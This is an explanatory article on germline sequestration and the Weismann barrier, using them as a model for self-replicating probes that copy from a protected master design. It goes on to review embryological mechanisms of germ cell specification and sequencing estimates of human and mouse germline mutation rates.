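# Germline Sequestration and the Weismann Barrier as a Model for Self-Replicating Probes That Copy Only from a Protected Master Design

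## Germline, soma and the idea of a protected master design

Germline sequestration is the early and lasting separation, during an animal's development, of the cells that will produce eggs or sperm from the cells that make up the rest of the body. The Weismann barrier, named after the German zoologist August Weismann (1834–1914), is the principle that hereditary changes in the body do not pass into those reproductive cells. In machines that build copies of themselves, errors can accumulate over many generations, and the machines can drift from what their designer intended. One proposed remedy is to build every new machine only from plans kept in a protected store, apart from daily use, but many animals have a similar arrangement and still evolve.

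### Mutation, inheritance and two sorts of cell

An animal begins as a single fertilised egg, which divides repeatedly. Before each division, the cell copies its DNA, a long molecule that stores hereditary information in a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit. The copying is very accurate but not perfect, and radiation and reactive chemicals also damage DNA between divisions. A lasting change in the sequence is called a mutation, and a cell passes its mutations to its daughter cells.

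A mutation can pass to the next generation only if it arises in the germline, the cells committed to producing eggs, sperm or spores. The soma is all the other cells of a body, and their DNA is lost when that body dies. A somatic mutation, such as one in a skin cell, may do nothing or may start a tumour, but no child will inherit it. The same change in a cell that goes on to make sperm can end up in every cell of a child.

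This split leaves out the cells of the early embryo, whose descendants include both gametes (eggs and sperm) and ordinary body cells. Haig, in *Transposable elements* (2016), uses the term "germ track" for the whole cellular path from one fertilised egg to the next. He divides it into the germ-stem, whose cells have both somatic and gametic descendants, and the germline proper, whose cells produce only gametes. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the transition between the two happens at an identifiable cell. The fertilised egg, P0, divides unequally: one daughter founds a lineage of body cells and the other, P1, stays on the germ track. Three more unequal divisions give P2, P3 and P4. Both daughters of P4 produce only germ cells, so P4 is the first cell of the germline, and P0 to P3 belong to the germ-stem.

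A mutation in P2 can therefore appear in both part of the worm's body and its offspring. Animals differ greatly in how long the germline and soma share a cell lineage. In mammals, the shared lineage covers the unspecialised cells of the early embryo, but in planarian flatworms, Haig points out, it includes adult stem cells, which can still become germ cells.

### What Weismann claimed

Charles Darwin had no explanation of inheritance when he published *On the Origin of Species*, but in 1868 he proposed one called pangenesis. As the Darwin Correspondence Project summarizes it, each part of an organism sheds minute granules, or "gemmules", which spread through its system, pass to the offspring and develop into parts like the ones they came from. On this hypothesis the body supplies the hereditary material, so a muscle enlarged by use could shed altered gemmules and the next generation could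 inherit the effect.

Weismann at first accepted the inheritance of acquired characters but later turned against it. Russell's *The interpretation of development and heredity* (1930) quotes an 1885 essay in which Weismann, after rejecting pangenesis, saw only two possibilities. Either the substance of the parent's germ cell goes through a cycle of changes, builds a body and returns to its starting state, or some of that substance is never used to build the body. He chose the second, holding that part of the substance, which he called "germ-plasm", is "reserved unchanged" for the germ cells of the next generation.

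Weismann proposed a mechanism for the idea in *The Germ-plasm* (published in German in 1892). According to Bline, Le Goff and Allard (2020), in *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*, he supposed that the egg's nucleus holds units called determinants, each responsible for a type of cell. Some divisions in the embryo distribute the determinants unequally, so that a future muscle cell receives those for muscle and little else. Other divisions copy the full set, which maintains a reserve. A body cell could never rebuild the full set from its fragment, so nothing that happened to that cell could alter the reserve.

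Weismann's mechanism was wrong, and by 1930 Russell wrote that biologists had replaced it with the view that every cell, somatic or germinal, contains the complete set of chromosomes. Cells differ in which genes they use. Haig notes that some organisms do discard DNA from their somatic nuclei, but much of it is repetitive sequence. Weismann's conclusion survived because later biologists found other grounds for it. Bline and colleagues trace the change to Edmund Beecher Wilson's 1896 textbook, which replaced the germ-plasm with the germ cell and drew inheritance as a line of germ cells, with each generation's body branching off to the side. Many people now credit that diagram to Weismann. Geneticists then made a similar substitution with the genotype, the set of genes that an organism inherits. The Weismann barrier, as the term is used today, is largely this later reconstruction.

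### The parts of the barrier

People often use "the barrier" to mean that germ cells are set aside early, divide few times and are isolated from changes in the body. A lineage can have one of these properties without the others.

Animals differ in when their germ cells are set apart from the body. In some, molecules from the mother mark out the future germ cells within the egg itself, while in others, signals from neighbouring tissues induce germ cells later. *A mammalian-like piRNA pathway in Axolotl* treats later induction as ancestral. An earlier split shortens the germ-stem and so reduces the number of mutations that body and gametes can share. Weismann's theory did not require an early split, though readers often suppose that it did. His germ-plasm could pass through cells that also gave rise to body tissue, provided that it stayed intact. Thomson already drew this distinction in a survey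 of 1899, writing that an unbroken line of germ cells seemed rather rare, whereas the continuity of the germ-plasm was constant.

The number of divisions matters because each one requires another round of copying. A lineage can produce many gametes with few successive divisions if it keeps a small stock of slowly dividing stem cells whose daughters multiply fast just before they mature, as *Does Shoot Apical Meristem Function as the Germline* describes in animals. For example, if a stem cell divides ten times and sends off one daughter each time, and each daughter then doubles ten times, the result is 10,240 cells, none more than 20 divisions from the start. An error in the stem cell reaches all its later products, while an error in the final burst reaches only a few. Plants do not set a germline aside early, but Vadlamudi and Aanen (2025), in *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*,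 note that plants limit divisions in the growing tips that form flowers. In men, by contrast, germ cells separate in the embryo but keep dividing throughout adult life.

Isolation depends on whether a change has a route into the inherited DNA, and it does not require separate germ cells. Ciliates, which are single-celled, keep two kinds of nucleus in the same cell. The micronucleus supplies the DNA for sexual reproduction, and its genes are silent. The cell uses the genes in the macronucleus, which it later replaces with a new one derived from the micronucleus.

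Biologists dispute how completely the germline is isolated in animals. Germ cells depend on the somatic cells around them for nutrients, hormones and signals, and Bline and colleagues would abandon the notion of a barrier altogether, partly because small RNA molecules from body cells enter maturing sperm. When experimenters took altered RNA fragments from the sperm of male mice on a high-fat diet and injected them into fertilised eggs, the offspring had metabolic faults. Such results are evidence against a sealed germline, but they do not show a mutation moving from the DNA of a body cell into the DNA of a sperm, which is the only thing the Weismann barrier rules out in its narrower, genetic sense.

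### Keeping changes out and keeping the record the same

The phrase "reserved unchanged" contains two claims. The isolation claim is that changes acquired by the body stay out of the hereditary record. The constancy claim is that the record itself does not change. Isolation is easily mistaken for constancy, because a record that the body cannot alter sounds as if it cannot be altered at all.

Weismann accepted the isolation claim but rejected the constancy claim over evolutionary time. According to the Embryo Project's entry on *The Germ-Plasm*, he thought the environment could modify the germ-plasm directly, as when temperature altered the traits of butterflies, and he saw variation in the germ-plasm as the cause of evolution. He thought such changes were too small to perceive within one generation. In Thomson's account, once Weismann had ruled out the inheritance of acquired characters,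 germinal variation and natural selection had to explain all evolutionary progress.

Evidence from animals supports him on this. A mutation in a sperm-producing cell can be inherited without crossing any barrier, because it arises within the germline. Vadlamudi and Aanen argue that because most mutations that have an effect are harmful, natural selection tends to favour arrangements that reduce their number in the germline. Some still occur, however, and lineages with an early and well-shielded germline have evolved into animals as different as bats and whales.

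### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

By 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of the subject, describes a tape that holds the design in coded form and three units that work on it. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, labels the units A, B and C and writes φ(X) for a tape that describes some machine X. The constructor, A, reads the tape and builds what it describes:

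A + φ(X) → X

The copier, B, makes a second tape without interpreting the first:

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

The controller, C, runs the copier, then the constructor, attaches the new tape to the new machine and releases the pair. If the tape describes A, B and C themselves, the result is self-reproduction:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The machine must both read its tape to build an offspring and copy the tape into it. If it only read the tape, the offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce. Writing a description of the tape onto the tape would not help, because that description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. The copier avoids this regress because it duplicates the marks on the tape without interpreting them. Cells likewise read DNA to make proteins and copy it before they divide.

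Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect its own parts and copy them directly. He objected that a working machine is "live and reactive", so examining it may disturb it, whereas a description does not change when it is read. The biologist C. H. Waddington made much the same point about organisms, which must combine a store of hereditary information inert enough to be reliable with a body active enough to affect its surroundings.

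The machine can also include a unit D that does useful work and is described on the tape. Damage to D does not affect the tape, so the offspring gets a sound D. An error in the part of the tape that describes D produces offspring with an altered D, and they pass the alteration on. An error in the part that describes A, B or C may end reproduction altogether. The isolation claim therefore holds for unit D, but the constancy claim fails. Von Neumann wanted it to fail, because he hoped that such machines would evolve to handle harder problems, and he considered the capacity for heritable mutation part of what self-reproduction means. Damage to the constructor is more awkward, since a faulty constructor might build another faulty one from a perfect tape. His scheme dealt with logic and left out fuel, repair and protection from the environment.

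### Self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a hypothetical spacecraft that would travel to another planetary system, gather raw material there and build copies of itself to travel further. Its appeal lies in doubling: if every probe builds two successors, the twentieth generation numbers more than a million. Errors that the probes inherit would multiply at the same pace. Under serial copying, where each probe makes its successor's plans from its own working plans, every error becomes part of the original for the next copy. The alternative is a master design, a stored description which the probe keeps apart from daily use and from which it makes all copies. (In a broadcast architecture the machines hold no plans at all and receive instructions from a central source.)

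| Role | Animal | Von Neumann's machine | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hereditary record | DNA of the germline | Tape | Master design |
| Reader and builder | Cell machinery that makes proteins, at first the egg's own | A | Constructor |
| Copier | Enzymes that replicate DNA | B | Copier |
| Working body | Soma | D | Engines, instruments, working copies of the plans |
| Change that ends with the body | Somatic mutation, injury | Damage to D | Wear, a corrupted working copy |
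| Change that offspring can inherit | Germline mutation | Altered tape | Error in the master, or in the copy of it that a new probe receives |

The match is weakest in the top row, because an animal has no original to go back to. Its germline is well shielded, but it is a chain of copies of copies. Whether a probe avoids this problem depends on what "copying from the master" means. Suppose one act of copying in a hundred introduces an uncorrected error. After 50 generations of serial copying, about 40 per cent of lineages carry at least one error. If every probe's plans come directly from a single original, only 1 per cent of probes carry an error, however many generations have passed. But a probe light years from home would probably carry its own master and give each successor a copy of it. The masters would then form a chain too, and the figure would return to about 40 per cent.

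### The conditions for natural selection

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals reproduce (multiplication), that offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and that individuals differ in inherited ways that affect how many offspring they leave (variation). Very simple systems can meet these conditions. In the early 1950s Nils Aall Barricelli devised a row of squares in which each whole number copied itself a fixed distance to the left or right, and a collision between two numbers produced a different one. *From Idea to Reality* reports that the rows adapted and then settled down, and that Barricelli was disappointed because the numbers never became anything more than numbers. The three conditions are enough to start selection, but they do not guarantee that it will produce anything interesting. Heritable drift, the build-up of inherited change whether or not selection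 favours it, requires even less, because the changes need not affect reproduction.

A master design would act on only one of these conditions, heredity. The probes would still multiply, as they are meant to, and they would still vary, because radiation would corrupt memory and constructors would turn out parts that differ slightly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites a remark very close to this idea by the philosopher Robert Brandon, that one can easily imagine replicators which repair themselves and so need not pass on changes in their structure. It also takes from Richard Dawkins a distinction between germ-line replicators, which could have an endless line of descendants, and dead-end replicators, which could not. A probe's working plans would be dead-end replicators, so damage to them would not pass to its descendants. The master is a germ-line replicator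 as soon as anything copies it for the next probe, and its errors can then be inherited like any germline mutation. Whether the probes could evolve would depend on how often such errors arise and go uncorrected, and on whether a constructor can pass on faults of its own that are not in the plans.

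## Embryology: how animals set aside and shield the germline

Primordial germ cells are the first cells in an embryo that are committed to producing eggs or sperm. Embryologists originally recognised them in stained slices of embryos by their large, round nuclei. Since the late twentieth century they have also looked for the products of genes such as *vasa*, which germ cells use in a wide range of animals, and this method can find the cells earlier. For example, Kao, Rivard and colleagues (2026) report in *The dynamic evolution of panarthropod germ cell specification mechanisms* that early researchers saw the silk moth's germ cells emerge late in development from the lining of the body cavities, but later researchers found them before the embryo's tissue layers had formed. A published date for the separation is therefore the latest it could have happened, and a better stain may show that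 it happened earlier. Stains can also make the separation seem earlier than it was, because some body cells use the same genes.

In fruit flies and roundworms, the mother supplies the egg with certain proteins and RNA molecules (short-lived copies of genes, from which cells make proteins). Biologists call this material germ plasm, and cells that end up with enough of it become germ cells. Unlike Weismann's germ-plasm, it lies outside the nucleus, in the cytoplasm, and affects only what a cell becomes. Nobody has found germ plasm in mouse eggs, and signals from neighbouring cells later cause some of the embryo's cells to become germ cells.

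### Inherited cytoplasm in flies and worms

A mother fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*) supplies each egg with germ plasm, also called pole plasm, which a protein called Oskar assembles at the rear end. After fertilisation the nucleus divides repeatedly while the egg remains a single compartment. After nine rounds, the nuclei move to the surface. *Coordinating Proliferation, Polarity, and Cell Fate in the Drosophila Female Germline* reports that some 10 to 15 of them become germ cell nuclei at the rear, where the membrane bulges around them. During the tenth cycle these buds pinch off as separate cells, called pole cells. The other nuclei share one cytoplasm until after the 13th division, so the germ cells are the first true cells in the embryo. The pole cells divide once or twice more and stop at a total of about 40.

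The buds have only that tenth cycle in which to close. In *GCL pruning of PIP3 establishes the soma-germline boundary*, Saiduddin, Pae and colleagues (2026) showed that a receptor called Torso can prevent them from closing. Torso is present at both ends of the embryo, where it helps to pattern the body. When active, it also switches on an enzyme that alters the fats in the membrane, and the contractile protein myosin then fails to gather where the bud should close. GCL, a protein in the pole plasm, removes Torso from the rear end. The researchers used blue light to switch on Ras, a link in the Torso pathway, at the rear of embryos that still had GCL. Pole cells were scarce or absent in 90 per cent of these embryos, against 20 per cent of similar embryos kept in the dark. The first thing the new membrane protects is the pole plasm, which breaks down if the buds stay open and leave it in contact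 with the rest of the egg.

Transplants show that pole plasm causes germ cells to form, rather than merely marking where they form. In the classic series, described by Kao and colleagues, experimenters made embryos sterile by destroying the rear cytoplasm with ultraviolet light. Injecting rear cytoplasm from a healthy embryo restored fertility, but injecting front cytoplasm did not. When experimenters placed pole plasm at the front of an embryo, pole cells formed there, and those cells became working germ cells once moved to the rear of a third, sterile embryo.

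Colonnetta, Goyal and colleagues (2022) qualified this result in *Preformation and epigenesis converge to specify primordial germ cell fate*. They found that germ plasm is not enough by itself, even in the fly, and that signals of the BMP family (bone morphogenetic proteins, which many animals use to direct development) also contribute. When a mutation weakens these signals, pole cells still form, but some fail to keep their genes silent and the germ plasm inside them ends up in the wrong place.

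In the roundworm *C. elegans* the founder is P4, the single cell produced by the four unequal divisions described earlier. At each division, droplets of protein and RNA called P granules go mainly to the cell that continues the germline. About 70 per cent of mutant worms without P granules are fertile, as Cassani and Seydoux (2022) point out in *Specialized germline P-bodies are required to specify germ cell fate*, although the way the granules are inherited had made them the obvious candidate for the cause of the cell's fate. The same paper describes a second kind of droplet, which surrounds the P granules and helps to control which of the mother's RNAs P4 keeps and uses. Worms whose mothers lacked two proteins that stabilise this second kind were all sterile. P4 divides once, into Z2 and Z3, which rest until the larva has hatched and found food.

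### Signals from neighbouring cells in mice and humans

A mouse embryo reaches the corresponding point about six and a half days after fertilisation, shortly after it implants in the womb. At that stage, the cells that will form the body make up a tissue called the epiblast. A neighbouring tissue outside the embryo proper releases a signal called BMP4, and another on the opposite side releases BMP inhibitors, so the signal weakens across the epiblast. Where it is strong, and with help from a second signal, Wnt, the repressor Otx2 declines and the genes *Blimp1* and *Prdm14* switch on. This produces a cluster of about 40 founder cells, according to *Integrin signaling in pluripotent cells acts as a gatekeeper of mouse germline*.

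In mouse embryos, whether a cell joins the germline depends more on its position than on its ancestry. Marlow (2015), in *Primordial Germ Cell Specification and Migration*, reports that nearly all epiblast cells can switch on *Blimp1* or *Prdm14* if experimenters supply BMP everywhere. Cells induced in culture produced working sperm in newborn mice that had no germ cells of their own. The ancestors of a mouse's gametes therefore still belong to the germ-stem until the signal arrives. Nobody knows why some cells in the zone of strong signal never become germ cells.

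Human germ cells appear in the second or third week of development, which researchers can rarely study directly for ethical and technical reasons, so most of the evidence comes from stem cells grown in a dish, as *Origin and segregation of the human germline* explains. In these cultures, the gene *SOX17* starts germ cell formation, which it does not do in mice. *TFAP2A+ embryonic progenitor cells undergo fate diversification* traced cultured human germ cells to a pool of cells that also gave rise to mesoderm (the future muscle, bone and blood) and to the membrane around the embryo. This fits the mouse evidence that the germline and soma share recent ancestors, although cultured cells are a poor guide to exact timing.

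Induction is probably the older route, and Kao and colleagues infer from the arthropod family tree that germ plasm evolved many times in that group alone. Some species with germ plasm can replace a lost germline by another route. In the small crustacean *Parhyale hawaiensis*, one cell of the eight-cell embryo founds the germline. If experimenters destroy that cell, the embryo has no germ cells, but the animal acquires some after hatching, apparently from mesoderm. A replacement germline would inherit any mutations that its source cells had already accumulated.

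### The protections and what each one limits

Germ cells face other threats besides copying errors and damage, and no single protection covers them all. Transposons (stretches of DNA that copy or move themselves around the genome) can insert themselves into working genes. Substances and chemical marks from the body might also alter what the offspring inherits.

| Protection | What it mainly limits | What it leaves open |
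|---|---|---|
| Silencing of body genes | Loss of germ cells to other fates | Mutation of every kind |
| Few divisions, resting eggs | Copying errors | Damage during the rest |
| piRNA system | Damage by transposons | Transposons that match no piRNA |
| DNA repair | Damage, and some copying errors | Faults that repair misses or makes worse |
| Removal of faulty cells | Damage that disables the cell | Mutations that the germ cell survives |
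| Erasing of chemical marks | Marks acquired before or during development | Changes in the DNA sequence |
| Blood-testis barrier | Traffic from the blood to maturing sperm | The stem cells that make sperm |

### Silencing the genes of the body

An early embryo contains many signals that push cells towards becoming muscle, nerve or gut. In several species, young germ cells shut down nearly all use of their genes, which keeps them from responding to these signals. To read a gene, a cell makes an RNA copy of it with the enzyme RNA polymerase II, which needs a helper, P-TEFb, to get beyond the start of most genes. Flies block P-TEFb with the protein Pgc, and worms block it with a different protein, PIE-1, according to *P-TEFb, the Super Elongation Complex and Mediator Regulate a Subset*.

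In *Somatic gene repression ensures physical segregation of germline and soma* (2026), Asaoka, Kayama and colleagues removed this protection from flies. Besides Pgc, fly germ cells contain Nanos, a protein that limits the entry of gene activators into the nucleus. The researchers disabled both proteins, and 878 RNAs became more abundant than in normal pole cells, many of them from genes that build the body. The altered pole cells grew protrusions as the embryo began to fold, pushed into the wall of the developing gut and stayed there. Dying pole cells appeared in nine of 16 such embryos and in none of 17 normal ones. Altered cells also invaded the gut wall after transplantation into normal embryos, so the defect was in the germ cells themselves. Reducing the activity of one body gene, *miranda*, largely prevented the invasion and the deaths.

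Silencing therefore keeps the germline from being lost, but this experiment gives no evidence that it makes the DNA more accurate. A pole cell that strays into the gut wall and dies leaves no descendants to inherit its mutations. Not all animals need a long period of silencing. Mouse germ cells silence their genes only briefly, and *Germ cell differentiation requires Tdrd7-dependent chromatin and transcriptome reprogramming* found that zebrafish germ cells start using their genes as early as the rest of the embryo does.

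### Fewer copies, and why males keep dividing

Fly pole cells and the worm's Z2 and Z3 cells spend much of embryonic life without dividing, which spares them copying errors. This is only partly true of mammals, although textbook accounts often extend it to them. *Inhibitory Phosphorylation of Separase Is Essential for Genome Stability and Viability* reports about 45 founder cells in the mouse at day 7.5 and more than 25,000 germ cells a week later, which requires at least nine doublings. The population doubles every 12.6 hours during the fastest phase, according to *Fance deficiency inhibits primordial germ cell proliferation*. In mammals, any reduction in copying comes later, and mostly in females.

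In the mouse, male and female germ cells start to develop differently at about day 13.5, when this growth ends. Female germ cells copy their DNA one last time and enter meiosis, the pair of divisions that halves the number of chromosomes. They stop partway through the first division, around the time of birth. A cell that has entered meiosis does not normally go back to ordinary division, so the ovary has a stock of resting egg cells and no dividing reserve. Marlow notes a long dispute, however, over whether female mammals can make new egg cells after birth. Human egg cells follow the same course and may rest for decades before ovulation.

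Male germ cells stop earlier, before meiosis, so they can resume ordinary division. Some become the stem cells that supply sperm from puberty onwards. This difference fits the number of gametes each sex produces. A stock laid down before birth can easily cover the few hundred eggs a woman releases in her life, but it would run out in a man, who makes tens of millions of sperm a day. Female flies keep germline stem cells as adults, so the early halt seen in women does not apply to females of all species.

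An egg cell that rests for 30 years avoids copying errors during that time, but radiation and reactive chemicals can still damage its DNA. The proteins that hold its chromosomes together also deteriorate, which is one reason eggs with the wrong number of chromosomes become more common as women age.

### Transposons, repair and the loss of faulty cells

When a transposon jumps in a germ cell, the new insertion can reach every later generation. Animals limit such jumps with piRNAs, short RNA molecules that work with Piwi proteins. Germ cells cut piRNAs out of longer RNAs, many of which contain fragments of old transposons. When a piRNA matches the RNA of an active transposon, its Piwi protein cuts that RNA. The cell can make more piRNAs from the pieces, so an active transposon strengthens the response against itself. A newly arrived transposon may match none of the cell's existing piRNAs, and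 can spread until the genome acquires a fragment of it.

This defence uses inherited material of its own. In worms, P granules gather proteins that make silencing RNAs and carry them into the next generation's germ cells. *Caenorhabditis elegans germ granules accumulate hundreds of low translation mRNAs* describes how, in mutants that cannot form the granules, imbalances among the silencing RNAs build up over generations. Eventually they shut down genes needed for RNA interference, and the worms can no longer use it to destroy RNA that matches foreign sequences. The original mutation is in the DNA, but the fault that grows over generations is in the small RNAs, so a protective system can drift even when the sequence it protects stays the same.

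Enzymes repair broken, altered or wrongly paired DNA in all cells, and fast-growing germ cells depend on them heavily. *Fance deficiency inhibits primordial germ cell proliferation* measured this dependence in mice without Fance, a protein that helps to repair DNA strands stuck together by chemical bonds. The mutants had about 40 per cent of the normal number of germ cells at day 11.5 and 12 per cent a day later. Few germ cells seem to get through the period of rapid division without repair. The counts do not show how many mutations the surviving cells carried, or how many repair prevents in a normal mouse.

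Cells that cannot be repaired often die, which also protects the next generation. Fly pole cells that get lost on the way to the gonad die too, although only their position is wrong. In the separase study, mice had a mutation in the control of separase, the enzyme that separates duplicated chromosomes. A normal number of germ cells reached the future gonads, but they had vanished by day 14.5. *In vitro differentiation of germ cells from stem cells* reports that female mice lose more than a third of their egg cells around birth even without any mutation. Many biologists suspect this is a form of quality control, but counting cells cannot show whether the ones that died were worse than the ones that survived.

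Whatever its extent, this removal can act only on faults that affect the germ cell. A mutation that stops the cell from dividing will not be passed on, but one in a gene used only in the eye has no effect there and will be passed on unless it happens to trigger repair when it occurs.

### Erasing marks and limiting traffic

Cells control their genes partly with chemical marks, such as methyl groups attached to the DNA, and can pass these marks to their daughter cells. Mouse germ cells arise from epiblast cells that already carry many of these marks. As the germ cells migrate towards the future gonads, they lose most of their DNA methylation and gain other marks on the proteins that the DNA winds around. Bline and colleagues note that cells probably need this resetting to become competent germ cells. It also removes much of the record of which genes their ancestor cells had switched on or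 off, whether through normal development or because of the environment.

The erasing does not change the DNA sequence, so it cannot correct a mutation. It may temporarily make mutations more likely, because methylation also helps keep transposons silent. The piRNA system is especially useful at this stage. In male mice, it guides new methyl groups to transposons before birth. Some marks also escape the erasing, which is a possible route for the leaks that later experiments tested.

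Sperm develop in narrow tubes lined with Sertoli cells, body cells that support them. At puberty, neighbouring Sertoli cells form tight seals that create the blood-testis barrier. The barrier keeps antibodies and many chemicals in the blood away from the maturing sperm, which carry proteins that the immune system would otherwise treat as foreign. But the stem cells that produce sperm lie outside the barrier, nearer the blood supply, so a chemical can damage their DNA without crossing it. A resulting mutation can recur in sperm for years.

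Germ cells need supplies from the body, so they cannot be completely sealed off from it. Small channels connect them to neighbouring body cells. According to Bline and colleagues, worms with faulty channel proteins become sterile because their germ cells stop multiplying, and germ cells do not mature properly in male or female mice that lack the channels.

### Counting founders and counting mutations

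Estimates of the number of founding cells depend on the method. *Genetic Mosaics and the Germ Line Lineage* cites counts of 30 to 50 germ cells in human embryos about four weeks old, identified by their shape and a stain for an enzyme. *On the number of founding germ cells in humans* gives a genetic estimate of about two. It attributes the difference to the stain, which also colours body cells, at least in mice, so some of the counted cells may never have become germ cells. The two figures may also refer to different stages, since 40 cells can descend from two. Estimates for the mouse differ in a similar way. *Genetic Mosaics and the Germ Line Lineage* traces the 40 or so visible cells to six precursors in the epiblast.

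Founders also leave unequal numbers of descendants. *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans* used mutations shared among siblings to reconstruct the cell lineages behind each parent's gametes. Single lineages supplied between 2 and 53 per cent of a parent's gametes. A new mutation at the root of the largest lineage would be on only one of two matching chromosomes, so about a quarter of that parent's gametes would carry it. The founders look alike in a stained embryo, so nobody could have predicted these differences from one.

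Embryology can show when and where the germline separates, and experiments on embryos can identify the causes, but neither can show how many mutations the separation avoids. In two imaginary animals, 30 cell divisions lead from fertilised egg to gamete, with an average of 0.1 new mutations per division. One animal sets its germline aside after three divisions and the other after 20, yet the gametes of both carry an average of three new mutations. Earlier separation only reduces the average number that arose in cells that also have descendants in the body, from two to 0.3. The total falls only if the germline also divides fewer times, copies its DNA more accurately, or repairs or discards more of its errors. Measuring any of these effects requires counting mutations in parents and offspring.

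## Sequencing: how many mutations reach the next generation in animals

Every child is born with several dozen changes in its DNA that neither parent was born with. Geneticists count them by sequencing, or reading the order of the four chemical units, called bases, along the DNA. A sperm or egg has one set of chromosomes, about three billion bases long, and a child's cells have two sets. Because the real changes are so few, even rare sequencing errors can easily outnumber them. An error rate of one in ten million across six billion bases would produce 600 false changes.

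### Counting in families, tissues and sperm

Most counts of new mutations come from trios, each a child and both parents. Researchers sequence all three, usually from blood, and look for bases at which the child differs from both parents. They read each stretch of DNA many times so that they can identify a random error in one read by comparing it with the others. Filters strict enough to remove the false changes also remove some real ones. *Multi-nucleotide de novo Mutations in Humans*, a study of 283 Icelandic trios, estimated that it had detected 91 per cent of the real single-base changes.

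Ordinary machines also miss part of the genome, because they read DNA in pieces of 150 to 200 bases, and software can place such pieces reliably in only about 84 per cent of it, according to *Long-read sequencing of trios reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*. Much of the rest is repetitive. In *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, Noyes, Sui and colleagues (2026) also used machines that read much longer pieces and found 20 to 40 per cent more new mutations in 73 children.

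Sequencing a third generation can help distinguish real mutations from sequencing errors. A mutation that came from a parent's egg or sperm is in every cell of the child, so each of the child's own children has an even chance of inheriting it, whereas a sequencing error is not inherited. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, applied this check to a family of 28 people, using five sequencing technologies. Of the 249 single-base changes that they attributed to a parent's germline, 242 also appeared in the next generation.

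Body cells need other methods because each one has mutations that its neighbours lack, and a sample of mixed cells dilutes these too much for ordinary sequencing to detect. Researchers can sequence a single cell if they first copy its DNA many times, although the copying adds errors. They can also sequence a clone, a group of cells with a recent common ancestor, because all the cells in it share that ancestor's mutations. Researchers grow some clones in a dish and cut others from tissue as small patches.

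Mutations are harder still to detect in sperm, because almost every mutation in a semen sample is in only one of the sperm that researchers sequence. Duplex sequencing deals with this by reading both strands of the same DNA molecule. A real mutation appears on both strands, whereas a reading or copying error usually affects only one. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, used a version that makes fewer than five errors per billion bases. At that rate, a sperm's three billion bases would yield fewer than 15 false changes, compared with the roughly 50 real ones that a 30-year-old father passes on. They measured the mutation rate in 81 semen samples from 57 men aged 24 to 75, and left out samples with very few sperm, in which stray body cells would have inflated the count.

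### The human rate

Porubsky and colleagues estimate the human germline mutation rate at 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ single-base changes per base per generation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.27 × 10⁻⁸), or about one change in every 85 million bases. They could examine 2.66 billion bases, and each child has two copies of these, so the rate amounts to about 62 new changes per child. The estimate has changed little since 2012, when *Rate of de novo mutations and the importance of father's age* reported 1.20 × 10⁻⁸ from 78 Icelandic trios.

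The researchers found about 12 more mutations per child that had arisen in the child's early embryo. These mutations belong to the germ-stem, whose cells give rise to both body and gametes. In the four family members whose children were also sequenced, nearly two-thirds of the embryonic mutations reached the next generation. Unlike the mutations from eggs and sperm, they were not significantly more likely to occur on the DNA inherited from the father.

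Single-base changes are also only part of the total. Some stretches of DNA repeat a short sequence end to end, and they often gain or lose repeats. Porubsky and colleagues counted about 65 such changes per child, and between 98 and 206 new mutations of all kinds. These totals come from one family, so they are a poor guide to how much the number varies between people, but they show that the usual figure of 60 to 70 per child leaves out many mutations.

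The best estimates of how parents' ages affect the number of new mutations come from larger samples. Jónsson, Sulem and colleagues (2017), in *Parental influence on human germline de novo mutations in 1,548 trios*, found 108,778 new mutations, or about 70 per child. The number from the father rose by 1.51 for each year of his age (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 1.57), and the number from the mother by 0.37 for each year of hers (0.32 to 0.43). A later paper, *A sibling study of variation in parental mutation rates*, gives similar figures of about 1.5 and 0.4, and attributes about 70 per cent of the variation between people to their parents' ages. In *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism*, the yearly increase ranged from 0.19 to 3.24 mutations across 33 families.

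### Germline and body cells compared

Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice*, made the first direct comparison of the two rates within the same species. They took skin cells called fibroblasts from a six-year-old boy and a five-day-old mouse, and sequenced six single human cells, four human clones and five single mouse cells. About 30 per cent of the somatic mutations and 25 per cent of the germline mutations they detected were probably false, and they corrected for both. The single human cells and the clones gave similar results, which suggests that copying the DNA for sequencing had not added many errors.

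| Single-base changes per base | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Germline, per generation | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Skin cell, since fertilisation | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Germline, per division | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Skin cell, per division | 2.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The boy's skin cells had about 23 times as many mutations per base as a child inherits, although they had existed for only six years and the parents' gametes came from adults. Per division, the difference is about 80 times. The larger figure assumes, as Milholland and colleagues state, that most mutations are copying errors. Sperm come from a lineage that has divided hundreds of times, so if many mutations arise independently of division, dividing by that number makes the germline look more accurate than it is. Other estimates per division are much lower. *Genomic stability of mouse spermatogonial stem cells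 in vitro* cites earlier figures by Lynch that put human body cells at roughly 5 to 25 times the germline rate.

The study sampled one type of cell from one young donor per species, so it could not show whether skin is typical. *The mutational landscape of human somatic and germline cells* (Moore, Cagan and colleagues, 2021) compared 29 cell types, several of them from the same people. Spermatogonia, the stem cells that produce sperm, had the lowest mutation rate. Neville and colleagues put the difference at 5- to 20-fold among cells that keep dividing. Their own comparison is the easiest to interpret because they applied the same method to blood and sperm from the same men. Blood gained single-base changes 7.6 times as fast as sperm per base per year on average, and the ratio in individual men ranged from 4.2 to 11.5.

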